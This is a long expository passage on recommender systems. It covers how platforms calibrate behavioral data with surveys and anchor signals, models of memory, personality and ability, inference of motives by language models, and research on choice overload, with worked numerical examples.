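Another proposal is to learn from a small survey sample how behavior relates to what people want, then apply that relationship to everyone. A survey of smart pantry owners might show that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes feel less conflicted. The pantry could then treat other owners according to their age without surveying them. This works only if the link between age and regret also holds for people who weren't surveyed and doesn't change over time.

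The other two proposals are to accept partial answers and to keep inversion separate from balancing several goals. A route planner can balance driving time against fuel because it has data on both, but a pantry has no data on regret until someone collects it.

### From an answer to a ranking score

Many large services now collect such data with surveys about single items. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The app shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, once the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the possible answers are satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Viewers click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so a million views produce about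 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

Engineers usually train a model on survey answers to predict how any viewer would answer about any video, and add the prediction to the weighted ranking score. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have all described such models. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in answers. Some of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict.

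A weak model has little effect on the ranking because its predictions stay close to the average. With the higher weight on dwell time, the friend's garden scored 0.264 and the stranger's car crash scored 0.310. Suppose an engineer adds 0.2 times the predicted probability that the viewer would be satisfied. If the model predicts 0.5 for the garden and 0.2 for the crash, the scores become 0.364 and 0.350, and the garden moves to the top. If a weaker model predicts 0.41 and 0.35, the scores become 0.346 and 0.380, and the crash stays on top. The engineer would have to raise the weight on the survey to about 0.77 to change the order.

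If one model learns from a million views and 100 survey answers at once, the answers have little effect on it. Li and colleagues therefore give the questionnaires their own small set of parameters. They then train the main model to score videos that people called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying, using a pairwise loss much like Bayesian Personalized Ranking.

A service with too few survey answers to train on can still use them to check its A/B tests. In their paper on the scrolling model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that increase engagement also improve survey answers. If so, the service can keep using its behavioral data, and if not, it should rely less on engagement.

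### "See less often" as an anchor

Another way to calibrate a log is to find one action in it whose meaning is clear. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter's recommended notifications, such as "User A just tweeted after a long time". They assumed that users never press "See less often" on a notification they value, and treated these presses as an anchor signal, a rare and deliberate action used to interpret common ones.

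Most people who dislike a notification never press the button, so Milli and colleagues also compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. People click on 7% of the random notifications, so 7% is the click rate for notifications they do not value. Of 100,000 chosen notifications, 50,000 are unvalued and get 3,500 clicks. If the chosen notifications get 10,000 clicks in all, the other 6,500 clicks, or 65%, are on notifications that people value.

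Suppose people also press "See less often" on 140 of the 10,000 notifications they clicked. All 140 presses must fall among the 3,500 unvalued ones, a rate of 4%. If 2,000 of the clicked notifications also led to a favorite (Twitter's former name for a like), and 4 of those got a press, then at that 4% rate about 4 / 0.04 = 100 of them were unvalued and 95% were valued. If 1,500 led to a click on a link, with 10 presses, then about 250 were unvalued and 83% were valued.

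This calculation lets use of the button depend on whether the user clicked first. An earlier version of the researchers' model did not, and its estimates were very different.

| Action | Estimated probability that the user values the tweet | Estimate if clicking does not affect use of the button |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retweeting it | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Favoriting it | 0.95 | 0.67 |
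| Replying | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Clicking a link in it | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Watching its video | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Clicking the notification | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Turning off notifications | 0 | 0 |

People often open a tweet before deciding that they dislike it, so clicked tweets get a disproportionate number of presses. Suppose the 100,000 notifications get 1,000 presses in all. An engineer who ignores the effect of clicking would estimate a 2% press rate for all unvalued notifications, clicked or not. From the 140 presses on clicked tweets, the engineer would then infer that 7,000 of those tweets were unvalued, and clicking would look like a sign of dislike.

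The estimates in the first column are plausible. They rank a reply slightly below a favorite, whereas Twitter's 2023 weights made a reply worth 27 likes. This may be partly because one action is more common than the other. The model also captures distinctions that a weighted sum cannot. Spending a long time in the app raises the estimate if the user entered through the notification (0.91), but hardly changes it if the user was already in the app (0.64).

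Still, the researchers found the fault in the earlier version because its results contradicted their expectations, so those expectations partly produced the sensible order. They did not compare the estimates with survey answers, which they list as a further test. Milli and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison with random notifications can count engagement as value. If the algorithm had learned to choose notifications that attract clicks, those notifications would get more clicks than random ones whether or not people valued them. The estimate for clicks in the example comes entirely from this comparison and does not use the button.

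A wrong anchor can reverse the ranking of two behaviors. Suppose an engineer uses favorites as the anchor instead, assuming that people favorite 20% of the tweets they value and none of the others. Users replied to 1,000 tweets, valued 500 of them and favorited 100 of those 500. They also favorited 60 of the tweets they didn't value to end an argument politely, which Milli and colleagues give as a real reason for favoriting. The engineer divides the 160 favorites by 0.2 and concludes that users valued 800 of the 1,000 tweets. Users also clicked links in 1,000 tweets, of which they valued 700 and favorited 140, so her estimate of 700 for link clicks is correct. She therefore ranks replies above link clicks, although people valued more of the tweets whose links they clicked. A larger log would only make her more confident in the same wrong ranking.

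### What the platforms reported

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* is the fullest public account of how calibration works in practice. It came out of a day-long workshop in which 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms, tried to agree on a list of propositions. The table gives the main propositions with some of the public evidence, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

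| Proposition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Engagement ranking keeps people on a service better than chronological order | In 2020, people on mostly chronological feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months |
| Rewarding quality often helps retention in the long run | Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality rules were more active after one month and less active after two years |
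| Posts that appeal to a varied audience tend to be better | On Facebook, comments that engaged people of different politics were more respectful and helpful |
| Item surveys pick up quality | Using predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of political misinformation by 12% in a 15-day Facebook test |
| Few people use controls, but their choices are informative | A Facebook model that predicted dislikes raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10% |
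| Ranking changes barely move general attitudes | Effects on well-being and polarization were typically under 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months |

The participants have firsthand knowledge of these systems, but most worked for companies with an interest in the conclusions, and readers cannot check what the unnamed platforms reported. The figures for chronological feeds measure time spent, while the claim about retention relies mainly on what the participants said. The review also found no strong evidence that explaining recommendations to users affects retention.

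The commercial case for surveys was the least settled. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not, and results depended on the wording of the question. According to the review, there was no known clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers keeps people on a service.

In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta claims that a survey model for short videos improved engagement, retention and satisfaction, and helped niche videos reach viewers. Randomly chosen viewers rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Lakhani (2026), in *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement*, reports that Meta's precision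 in identifying videos that match users' interests rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, although press accounts of the figure differ.

These are a company's claims about its own product, and the survey question limits what they can show. A viewer may agree that a crash video matches her interests and still wish she had not watched it. Li and colleagues similarly note that questions about interests measure fairly lasting tastes, while questions about satisfaction measure the experience of one video. Neither kind of question measures what she would want after thinking it over.

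### Asking about the alternatives

The value of a recommendation also depends on what the person would otherwise do. One of the researchers who wrote *Recommendation and Temptation* ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. A service that recommends only enriching films may lose the viewer to something worse.

The model therefore estimates the enrichment she can expect from a recommendation, which is

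P(she picks the film) × its enrichment + P(she does something else) × average enrichment of the alternatives

Suppose a service can recommend a drama or a thriller.

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Chance she picks it | Expected enrichment if the alternatives are worth 3 | If they are worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 8 | 20% | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Thriller | 6 | 60% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Nothing | | | 3.0 | 7.0 |

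The thriller is the better suggestion if she would otherwise gamble online, but it is worse than no recommendation if she would otherwise study for an exam.

To estimate these numbers, the service needs each person's ratings and a log of what it offered her and what she chose, including the times she chose nothing. The software describes each person and each title with two short lists of numbers, one for enrichment and one for temptation, and adjusts the lists to match both the ratings and the choices as closely as possible. The log doesn't show what she did when she turned everything down, so the method assumes that the pull of the alternatives follows a bell curve, which it fits to the choices. It takes the alternatives' average enrichment from a short survey about life off the platform.

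It also assumes that how strongly an alternative attracts people is unrelated to how enriching it is. That is doubtful, since the alternatives that most easily draw people away late at night may well be among the worst for them.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method produced more enrichment than four rival recommenders, including ones that used only clicks or only ratings. A second test used real ratings from MovieLens. Because that dataset does not record what people were offered, the researchers simulated the choices and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. In both tests, the users behaved according to the model, so the results show that the method works if the model is right. A test on real people, with a record of the options they were offered, would be much more informative.

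### Training for return visits

Some engineers would rather keep using behavioral data but choose a better signal, such as whether people come back over the following weeks. *Recommendation and Temptation* cites 2024 work by Agarwal and colleagues, who treat the probability of returning as a sign of long-term satisfaction. The scrolling model provides a good argument for this, because in it a user's impulsive side can prolong a session but the deliberate side decides whether to start one. Data on returns also covers every user without requiring a survey.

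Return visits respond slowly and only slightly to changes in ranking. *DrEM* (2026) tested a new way of combining predictions on 5.1% of a short-video platform's traffic for seven days. Seven-day retention rose by 0.017% in one comparison and 0.020% in another, while time in the app rose by about 0.12%. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports no consensus on how to find the weights that maximize retention. Experiments have to be so large and long that a company can try only a few combinations of weights, and estimates from ordinary logs mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.

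The best published results come from companies that waited to see longer-term effects. When YouTube added watch time to its target in 2012, clicks fell at first and retention later rose. When it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. These results and Facebook's two-year test suggest that some of the harm critics attribute to behavioral data comes from measuring behavior over too short a time, which a company can correct without a survey.

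Critics answer that habit also brings people back, as the drop in use after the 2018 Facebook trial suggests. Unlike the viewer in the scrolling model, a real person may open an app before thinking about it, or return because her friends are there. A company can therefore use return visits to detect a feed bad enough to drive people away, but not one that people regret using and keep opening.

### Where calibration breaks

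Surveys have an advantage over likes and "not interested" marks because the service picks at random whom to ask, but it cannot control who answers. Suppose it surveys 1,000 young viewers and 1,000 older viewers. Ten young viewers answer, and 5 of them (50%) are satisfied. Forty older viewers answer, and 32 of them (80%) are satisfied. The raw average is 37 satisfied answers out of 50, or 74%. Weighting the two age groups equally gives 65%, which is correct if the people who answered resemble others their age. If satisfied viewers of every age are more likely to answer, both figures are too high, and the service cannot detect the error from its logs.

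Kuaishou's rule of surveying users only after they have watched seven seconds or half the video has a similar effect. The rule is sensible because respondents need to have seen some of the video, but it leaves out people who swiped away at once, who probably liked it least. Several platforms in the 2024 review also found that the same survey model's performance varied by user and by subject, such as cats or politics. They may need more survey answers for the users and subjects where behavior is most likely to differ from what people want.

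A model trained on survey answers can also end up predicting engagement instead of satisfaction. With so few answers, it relies heavily on behavioral features, and the easiest pattern to learn is that people are usually satisfied with what they watch to the end. If that were true of 80% of completed views, a model that learned only this pattern would predict 0.8 for every completed view, including the 20% that left people unsatisfied. It would look accurate on average, but its predictions would rise and fall with watch time, which the ranking already rewards.

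The usual checks would not catch this. Li and colleagues validated their questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers also had higher-than-average behavioral signals, and dissatisfied viewers lower ones. This suggests that people did not answer carelessly, but a survey is most useful where it disagrees with behavior. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which aims to correct bias in satisfaction labels, counts watch time, retention and likes among its "user satisfaction metrics" and concludes from their rise that the system matches true satisfaction better. *MTRec*, which estimates a hidden "mental reward", likewise reports a 7% increase in viewing time in its online test. A better test would check whether the model gives low scores to views that people finished and then called unsatisfying.

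Creators already exploit engagement signals and may learn to exploit surveys too. A 2019 Facebook analysis found that people mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular American identity-based pages, chiefly by copying posts that had already done well. Users also report or block posts to push down content they oppose, so some platforms cap the effect of these actions or score each user's trustworthiness. The 2024 review gives no example of creators gaming surveys, and random sampling makes it hard to recruit respondents in advance. But a creator could tell viewers to choose the top answer if a survey appears, or copy whatever features the prediction model scores highly.

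The company can also choose a survey question to justify a change it already wants to make. Workshop participants described testing wordings to find an innocuous question whose answers would justify a more controversial demotion of some posts. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but the answers to a question chosen for that purpose reflect what the company wanted to remove at least as much as what users wanted to see.

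## Recommenders built on models of personality, memory and ability

Calibrating a log requires an assumption about how behavior relates to the mind. Some researchers take that assumption from psychology, where others have already tested theories of memory and personality outside recommender systems. Lex, Kowald and colleagues (2021) review this work in *Psychology-informed Recommender Systems* and divide the recommenders into those inspired by cognition (how people remember, attend and reason), those that use personality, and those that use affect (moods and emotions).

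A recommender built on a psychological theory goes beyond behaviorism if its engineers use evidence other than the log of user behavior, or judge the system by something other than the behavior it predicts. If they fit the theory to the log and keep it because it predicts the log better, they are only predicting clicks better, and the critics' objection still applies.

### Memory and repeat listening

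Among the cognitive models, recommender researchers have made much use of part of ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought—Rational), a theory of the mind developed by the psychologist John Anderson and others. It includes a formula for how easily a person can retrieve something from memory:

B = ln Σ t^(−d)

Here t is the time since each past encounter with the item, d is the rate of forgetting, usually set to 0.5, and the sum runs over all encounters. A music recommender treats each play of a song as an encounter and ranks songs by B. Suppose a listener heard song A twice, 1 hour and 10 hours ago, and song B twice, 2 hours and 3 hours ago.

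| | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| Now | ln(1 + 0.316) = 0.27 | ln(0.707 + 0.577) = 0.25 |
| One hour later | ln(0.707 + 0.302) = 0.01 | ln(0.577 + 0.5) = 0.07 |

Song A leads at first because she heard it very recently. An hour later song B is ahead, although she has heard neither again, because forgetting is fastest just after a play. The formula counts plays when d = 0 and ranks songs by their latest play when d is very large.

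Reiter-Haas, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Music Relistening Behavior Using the ACT-R Framework*, tested the formula on 1.7 million plays by 150 users of the music site Last.fm. On average, 66% of a user's plays were repeats. At each of 811,025 points in the logs, the model used the previous week's plays to predict which songs the user would play in the rest of the session. If the user went on to play five different songs, the score was the share of the model's top five predictions that were among them.

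The formula averaged 10.4%, against 10.2% for a list of the most recently played songs. Adding terms for familiarity and for songs that often appear in the same session raised this to 11.1%. But when predicting the next song, the combined model was right 3.0% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the most-recent list and 15.9% for a method that estimated which song usually follows which.

Reiter-Haas and colleagues also tried a component that comes closer to modeling enjoyment. It gave a play a positive value if the listener heard at least two-thirds of the song and a negative value if they heard a third or less. By itself it scored 4.8%, while a version that counted every play equally scored 8.4%. They explain that recently played songs tend to be played again, so marking them down makes the predictions worse. An engineer who keeps whatever predicts best would therefore drop the component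 that records when a listener abandons a song.

Engineers at the streaming service Deezer built the theory into the training of a neural network called PISA (Tran, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2024, *Transformers Meet ACT-R*). PISA predicted the ten songs of a user's next session from the user's previous 20 or 30 sessions. It gives more weight to songs with high activation when it summarizes a session or a user. The table gives nDCG, a ranking score that rewards correct predictions near the top of the list.

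| Method | Last.fm | Deezer |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ten most-played songs | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| ACT-R model that recommends only repeats | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| TIFU-KNN, which uses similar users' repeat habits | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| PISA | 12.2% | 11.2% |

On Deezer, the memory model alone barely beat a list of favorites. PISA's advantage on Last.fm came from songs new to the user, which the memory model cannot recommend. On repeated songs, the memory model scored 13.9% and PISA 11.5%.

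PISA's aim is still behaviorist. It is trained with the pairwise loss of Bayesian Personalized Ranking to rank songs people played above songs they did not, and it is tested on later plays. Ease of recall is also a doubtful measure of what people want to hear, since people remember advertising jingles very well. Tran and colleagues justify the link with evidence that repeated exposure makes people like music more, up to a point, but they acknowledge that PISA does not model curiosity. Lex and colleagues warn that the memory formula favors content similar to what a person has seen recently and often, which could reinforce existing beliefs when the content is political news.

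Logged data can also fit a psychological theory for reasons unrelated to the theory. Lex and colleagues describe a study by Bollen and co-authors on whether memories become more positive with time. In existing data, films received higher ratings when people rated them longer after release. But in a user study, ratings fell as the gap between watching and rating grew. One explanation for the higher ratings in the existing data is that people who seek out an old film tend to pick one with a good reputation.

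The memory formula is easier to test in education than in music, where there is no comparable way to check whether someone wanted to hear a song. Mozer and Lindsey, also cited in the survey, combined a variant of the formula with collaborative filtering to predict whether a student still knows an item such as a vocabulary word, which a teacher can check with a quiz.

### Personality and mood

Most recommenders that use personality rely on the five-factor model, which describes people by openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists measure these traits with questionnaires. In a short one, people rate ten statements, such as "I see myself as anxious, easily upset," on a seven-point scale. A longer one has 44 statements. A fixed formula combines the answers into a score for each trait.

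Because many people will not fill in a questionnaire, some researchers estimate personality scores from other data instead. Lex and colleagues list attempts based on social media posts, Instagram pictures and eye movements. One system infers players' traits from their posts and recommends games that people with similar traits play. Another infers the traits of a cooking site's members from their recipe reviews.

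The scores usually enter the recommender through a weighted sum:

similarity = λ × similarity of ratings + (1 − λ) × similarity of traits

With λ at 0, the system can find like-minded people for a new member who has not rated anything. Suppose her five trait scores are 4, 3, 2, 4 and 3 on a five-point scale. A member with scores of 5, 3, 2, 4 and 2 differs from her by one point on each of two traits, a distance of √2, or about 1.4. A member with scores of 2, 4, 4, 3 and 3 is √10, or about 3.2, away. The system would give more weight to the first member's tastes.

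A recommender for conference attendees compares people by the correlation between their trait scores, which captures the pattern of highs and lows but ignores their overall level. It therefore treats someone with scores of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 as identical to someone with scores of 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4, although the second person scores two points higher on every trait.

A recommender can also use personality to decide how varied a list should be. In the BookCrossing study, Ziegler and colleagues diversified lists to the same degree for every reader of a given version. Lu and Tintarev instead based the degree on each listener's personality traits. In their pilot study, for example, extraversion was related to variety in musical key, and agreeableness to variety in the number of artists.

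Studies report gains from recommenders that use personality, but the gains are poorly measured. In their survey, Lex and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and co-authors, with more than 1,800 participants, in which satisfaction rose when the recommender took personality into account. A second study, on MovieLens, found statistically significant correlations between personality traits and members' retention, engagement and rating patterns. In a sample of 1,800, though, even a correlation of 0.05 is significant, and it would explain only 0.25% of the variation. Lex and colleagues conclude that researchers do not understand well how much personality affects the perceived quality of recommendations, or how much this effect varies between people.

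A recommender that uses a questionnaire partly escapes the critique, because the answers are evidence that is not in the behavior log. A recommender that calculates trait scores from the log does not, because the scores add no information about the person. They can still improve predictions by drawing on what psychologists know about people with similar scores. In both cases the designer learns what someone is like, which is not the same as learning what that person wants, since an extravert may want a quiet evening.

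Moods and emotions change faster than personality. Lex and colleagues define an emotion as a response to a particular stimulus that lasts seconds to minutes, and a mood as a weaker state that lasts minutes to hours. They credit Judith Masthoff with early work on the idea that the first items in a sequence affect a person's mood and therefore their opinion of later items. If that is right, a low rating for the third song may partly reflect the mood created by the first two. In *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*, Hasan and Bunescu (2025) call for large datasets that record affect, and for researchers to describe these states with terms from psychology instead of everyday words.

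### Ability and energy saving

"Behaviorism Is Not Enough" pointed to a recommender that suggests energy-saving measures a household can manage. Its co-author Martijn Willemsen has worked on such systems with Alain Starke and Chris Snijders. They use the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and puts people and tasks on one scale:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

P is the chance that a household takes a particular measure, just as in a test it is the chance that a student answers a question correctly. It is calculated by applying σ, the function from the earlier sections, to the gap between ability and difficulty. The values below are invented.

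| Measure | Difficulty | P for a household with ability −1 | P for a household with ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off lights | −2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Washing clothes in cooler water | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Sealing drafty windows | 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Installing solar panels | 3 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Researchers estimate each measure's difficulty from how many households take it, and each household's ability from how many measures it takes. The recommender then suggests measures whose difficulty is close to the household's ability. For the household with an ability of 1, it suggests sealing the windows rather than switching off lights, which the household almost certainly does already.

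Unlike a viewing recommender, this system treats what a household has done as evidence of what it could do next, and does not count an untried measure as unwanted. Its goal of saving energy is not inferred from the log. But the model reduces every reason for not acting to one ability score, so a tenant who is not allowed to alter the windows and a homeowner who does not want to make the effort get the same score if they have taken the same number of measures.

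*Saving energy in 1-D*, an online choice experiment with 196 users, supports the matching. It reports that people preferred measures that fitted their Rasch profile to measures that fitted their attitude to conservation. This result also gives some support to behaviorism, since what people did was a better guide to useful advice than their attitudes.

Starke, Willemsen and Snijders (2021), in *Promoting Energy-Efficient Behavior*, tested whether showing how many others take each energy-saving measure encourages people to save energy. None of these social messages directly increased the number of measures people chose, compared with a version that showed the energy saved in kilowatt-hours. But people were more likely to pick a measure from the list if it had a high adoption rate, and the messages improved their opinion of the interface.

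Oonk, Starke and Willemsen (2025) report in *Goal setting and signposting in a rasch-based recommender system* that users of the earlier systems had good experiences, but that tailored advice did not lead to higher energy savings overall, even when social norms were displayed. Measuring behavior revealed a failure that questionnaires about the experience would have missed. They suggest that one possible reason is that users browsed freely with no target in mind. They therefore had 202 people use a version called Saving Aid in a study of goals and of messages that appeal to users' values. Choosing a measure on a screen is still only an intention, however, and people often fail to act on their intentions.

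### Motives inferred by language models

The systems described so far each start from one theory and a few numbers. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model propose motives in ordinary words. They cite the inversion problem as their reason, arguing that assistants that record only what people do tend to repeat or speed up existing habits.

One system takes screenshots as a person uses a computer, and a model turns these into factual observations, for example that a writer asked a chatbot for a more theoretical draft and then rejected the result as pretentious. A second model groups observations that recur or are in tension, writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group, and lists the supporting evidence. It does this for each day, then repeats the step on the daily insights to find motives that persist. For the writer, it inferred a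 wish to appear theoretically sophisticated and a worry about being inaccessible.

One observation can support several insights. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone juggling administrative tasks. This suggests that she overcommits if she also volunteers for extra work in her laboratory, but that she is procrastinating if she has left important work unfinished. The behavior alone does not determine which is true, so the language model's choice depends partly on what it has learned about why people act as they do.

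Zhao and colleagues checked their inferences by asking the people concerned, whereas the engineers at Deezer checked theirs by predicting the next action. Nine participants recorded their screens for at least four days and gave 174 ratings, from −3 to 3, to these inferences and to statements from an existing method that stays closer to observable facts.

| Average rating | Insights | Factual statements |
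|---|---|---|
| "This statement about me is accurate" | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| It reveals who I am, "not just what I do" | 1.17 | −0.37 |

The gain in depth is large, though the question favors statements about motives over statements about actions. Zhao and colleagues say that accuracy did not fall, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With nine people, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two methods are equally accurate, and the insights were less accurate on average.

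People are also poor judges of descriptions of themselves. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, telling each that it was an individual one, and on average they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. One insight in the new study was that a participant's use of productivity tools showed an intention to work but often began only after tasks had piled up, which is true of many people. A stronger test would be to mix in insights about other participants and see whether people could pick out their own.

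Some errors were discovered only because participants could object. The software treated one man's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not consider this a problem. Another participant found that the insights about her were inaccurate because the recording took place during spring break.

In a further study, 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for 35 of their own tasks, such as writing a report. On a seven-point scale, proposals based on insights scored 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, against 3.84 for proposals based only on the task. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. Participants rated the proposals without trying them, and people may judge a plan differently after trying it. The idea has not yet been tested in recommenders. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a feed could show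 fewer boastful posts to someone prone to comparing herself with her peers.

### The privacy cost

A person who fills in a personality questionnaire knows roughly what she is disclosing. If software infers her neuroticism from her posts, she may not know that the score exists, and declining the questionnaire does not protect her. Lex and colleagues write that some users could find the use of personality invasive, that personality may be irrelevant to what some users want, and that how to use it while respecting privacy is an open problem. The Rasch recommender uses much less personal information, only which energy-saving measures a household takes.

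Behavior Latticing needs far more data. Zhao and colleagues suggest recording people for longer, which is the obvious remedy for the spring-break error but would increase the amount collected. They also warn that others could use the technique for surveillance or persuasion. An insight that a woman compares herself with her peers when work goes badly could help a feed avoid upsetting her, or help an advertiser choose when to approach her. Their software discards screenshots that show sensitive websites, and they call for explicit consent and for users to control what it collects. But screenshots can also capture emails and messages from other people, who have not consented.

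## Choice overload and what browsing behavior hides

Recommender researchers also took from psychology the idea of choice overload, which is that people who face too many options find it harder to choose and end up less happy with what they pick. A good recommender is especially likely to cause this. If a list of twenty films has only three that a Netflix member would consider, she can quickly dismiss the rest. But when the recommender predicts her taste well, she would enjoy all twenty and has to turn down nineteen of them.

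If she then spends six minutes reading descriptions, she may be enjoying the selection or struggling to decide, and the log records six minutes either way. Lists are convenient for testing the critics' argument because researchers can randomly vary what people see, record what they do and question them a few minutes later.

### Jam, chocolate and two reviews

The best-known evidence for choice overload comes from experiments that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. At a tasting booth in a Californian supermarket, they displayed sometimes 24 jams and sometimes 6, and gave shoppers who stopped a coupon for a dollar off a jar.

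| | 24 jams | 6 jams |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who passed the booth | 242 | 260 |
| Stopped | 145 (60%) | 104 (40%) |
| Bought jam | 4 (3% of those who stopped) | 31 (30% of those who stopped) |

The larger display may have drawn in people with little interest in jam, which would lower its sales rate among those who stopped. Counting everyone who passed avoids this problem, and 12% of those who passed the smaller display still bought jam, compared with 2% for the larger one. The number of jams people tasted would not have shown this difference, because it averaged about one and a half at both displays.

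In a second experiment, students chose a chocolate from either 30 or 6. Those with 30 found choosing more enjoyable but also harder, and they were less satisfied with their chocolate. When Iyengar and Lepper let the students take their payment in chocolates or cash, 12% of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from 6.

Many replications quickly followed, according to the review *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*. But when Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd ran three studies with 598 people to find out when the effect appears, only having to justify the choice made much difference among the factors they tested. In 2010 they pooled 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger selection was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

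The results varied widely from one experiment to another, though, and an average of zero can hide real effects. If a large selection lowers satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations in half of all situations and raises it by 0.4 in the other half, the average is zero even though the number of options matters every time. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) looked for what separates these situations, using 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that overload is more likely under four conditions:

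- the options are hard to compare, for instance because none is clearly best
- the task is demanding, for instance because time is short
- people are unsure what they like
- people want to choose with little effort

Some experiments fit this pattern well. In one, by Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues, 24 people had 30 seconds to pick the best result on a search page, and they were more satisfied and confident when the page had six results than when it had 24. A tired Netflix member with a row of equally promising films probably meets at least three of the four conditions. But if journals were more willing to publish experiments in which a condition mattered, the 2015 review overstates how reliably the four conditions predict overload.

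Later research suggests that the number of options can be too small as well as too large. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment with 1.6 million online shoppers. As the number of recommended products grew, people first became more likely to buy one, then less likely. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* offered people one, four or sixteen mental health exercises. Those offered four or sixteen appeared more likely to do an exercise, and reported more satisfaction with their decision, than those offered one.

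### Twenty good films

Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding choice overload in recommender systems*, tested whether better recommendations cause the problem. About 170 people rated some films so that a matrix model trained on MovieLens data could learn their tastes. Each person then saw one of three lists and chose a film from it:

- the five films with the highest predicted ratings
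- the twenty films with the highest predicted ratings
- the five highest, followed by fifteen films with progressively lower predictions

The third list separates the effect of having many films from the effect of having many good ones. If length alone makes choosing hard, both long lists should be hard to choose from, but if the difficulty comes from having many good options, only the second list should be.

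Participants then answered questions about how varied and attractive the list was, how hard it was to choose, and how satisfied they were with their film. Bollen and colleagues used the answers to trace how the list affected satisfaction, much as in Knijnenburg's evaluation framework. The twenty best films made a more attractive list than the five best, which raised satisfaction, but they were also harder to choose from, which lowered it. The two effects offset each other, so people choosing from twenty good films were not clearly happier with their choice than people choosing from five.

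This result is weaker than what Iyengar and Lepper found with chocolates, because the longer list did not leave people less satisfied. It also does not prove that the two lists were equally good, because with fewer than 60 people per list, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation. Participants also judged their choice soon after making it, before watching the film.

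Bollen and colleagues also recorded what people did on the page. People given the long, attractive list searched more intensively and spent longer looking at information about the films. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of difficulty because the questionnaire answers also suggested difficulty, but without those answers they could just as easily have interpreted it as enthusiasm.

*Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) reports that Bollen and colleagues suggested reducing choice overload by including some lower-quality items, which would make the list seem more varied and the choice more satisfying. A few weak films are easy to reject, but they take up space the service could give to films the member would like.

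### Films with equal scores and different features

The alternative is to keep the predicted ratings high and make the films less alike. A matrix model describes each film with numbers called latent features. These have no labels, although one may happen to be high for violent films or for old ones. A predicted rating combines all the features, so it can be the same for two quite different films.

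Suppose a model has only two features and a member's weight on each is 1, so her predicted rating for a film is the sum of its two feature values.

| Film | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Predicted rating | Distance from film A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | |
| B | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| D | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The distance between two films is the difference in their first feature plus the difference in their second. To build a diversified list, the software

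1. keeps only films with high predicted ratings
2. puts one of them on the list
3. adds the film that lies farthest from those already on the list
4. repeats the third step until the list is full.

An ordinary list of two would contain A and B, which the model represents as nearly the same film. The diversified list contains A and D, which lowers the predicted rating by a tenth of a star. Ziegler and colleagues had diversified book lists using Amazon's subject categories, but this method uses only the ratings.

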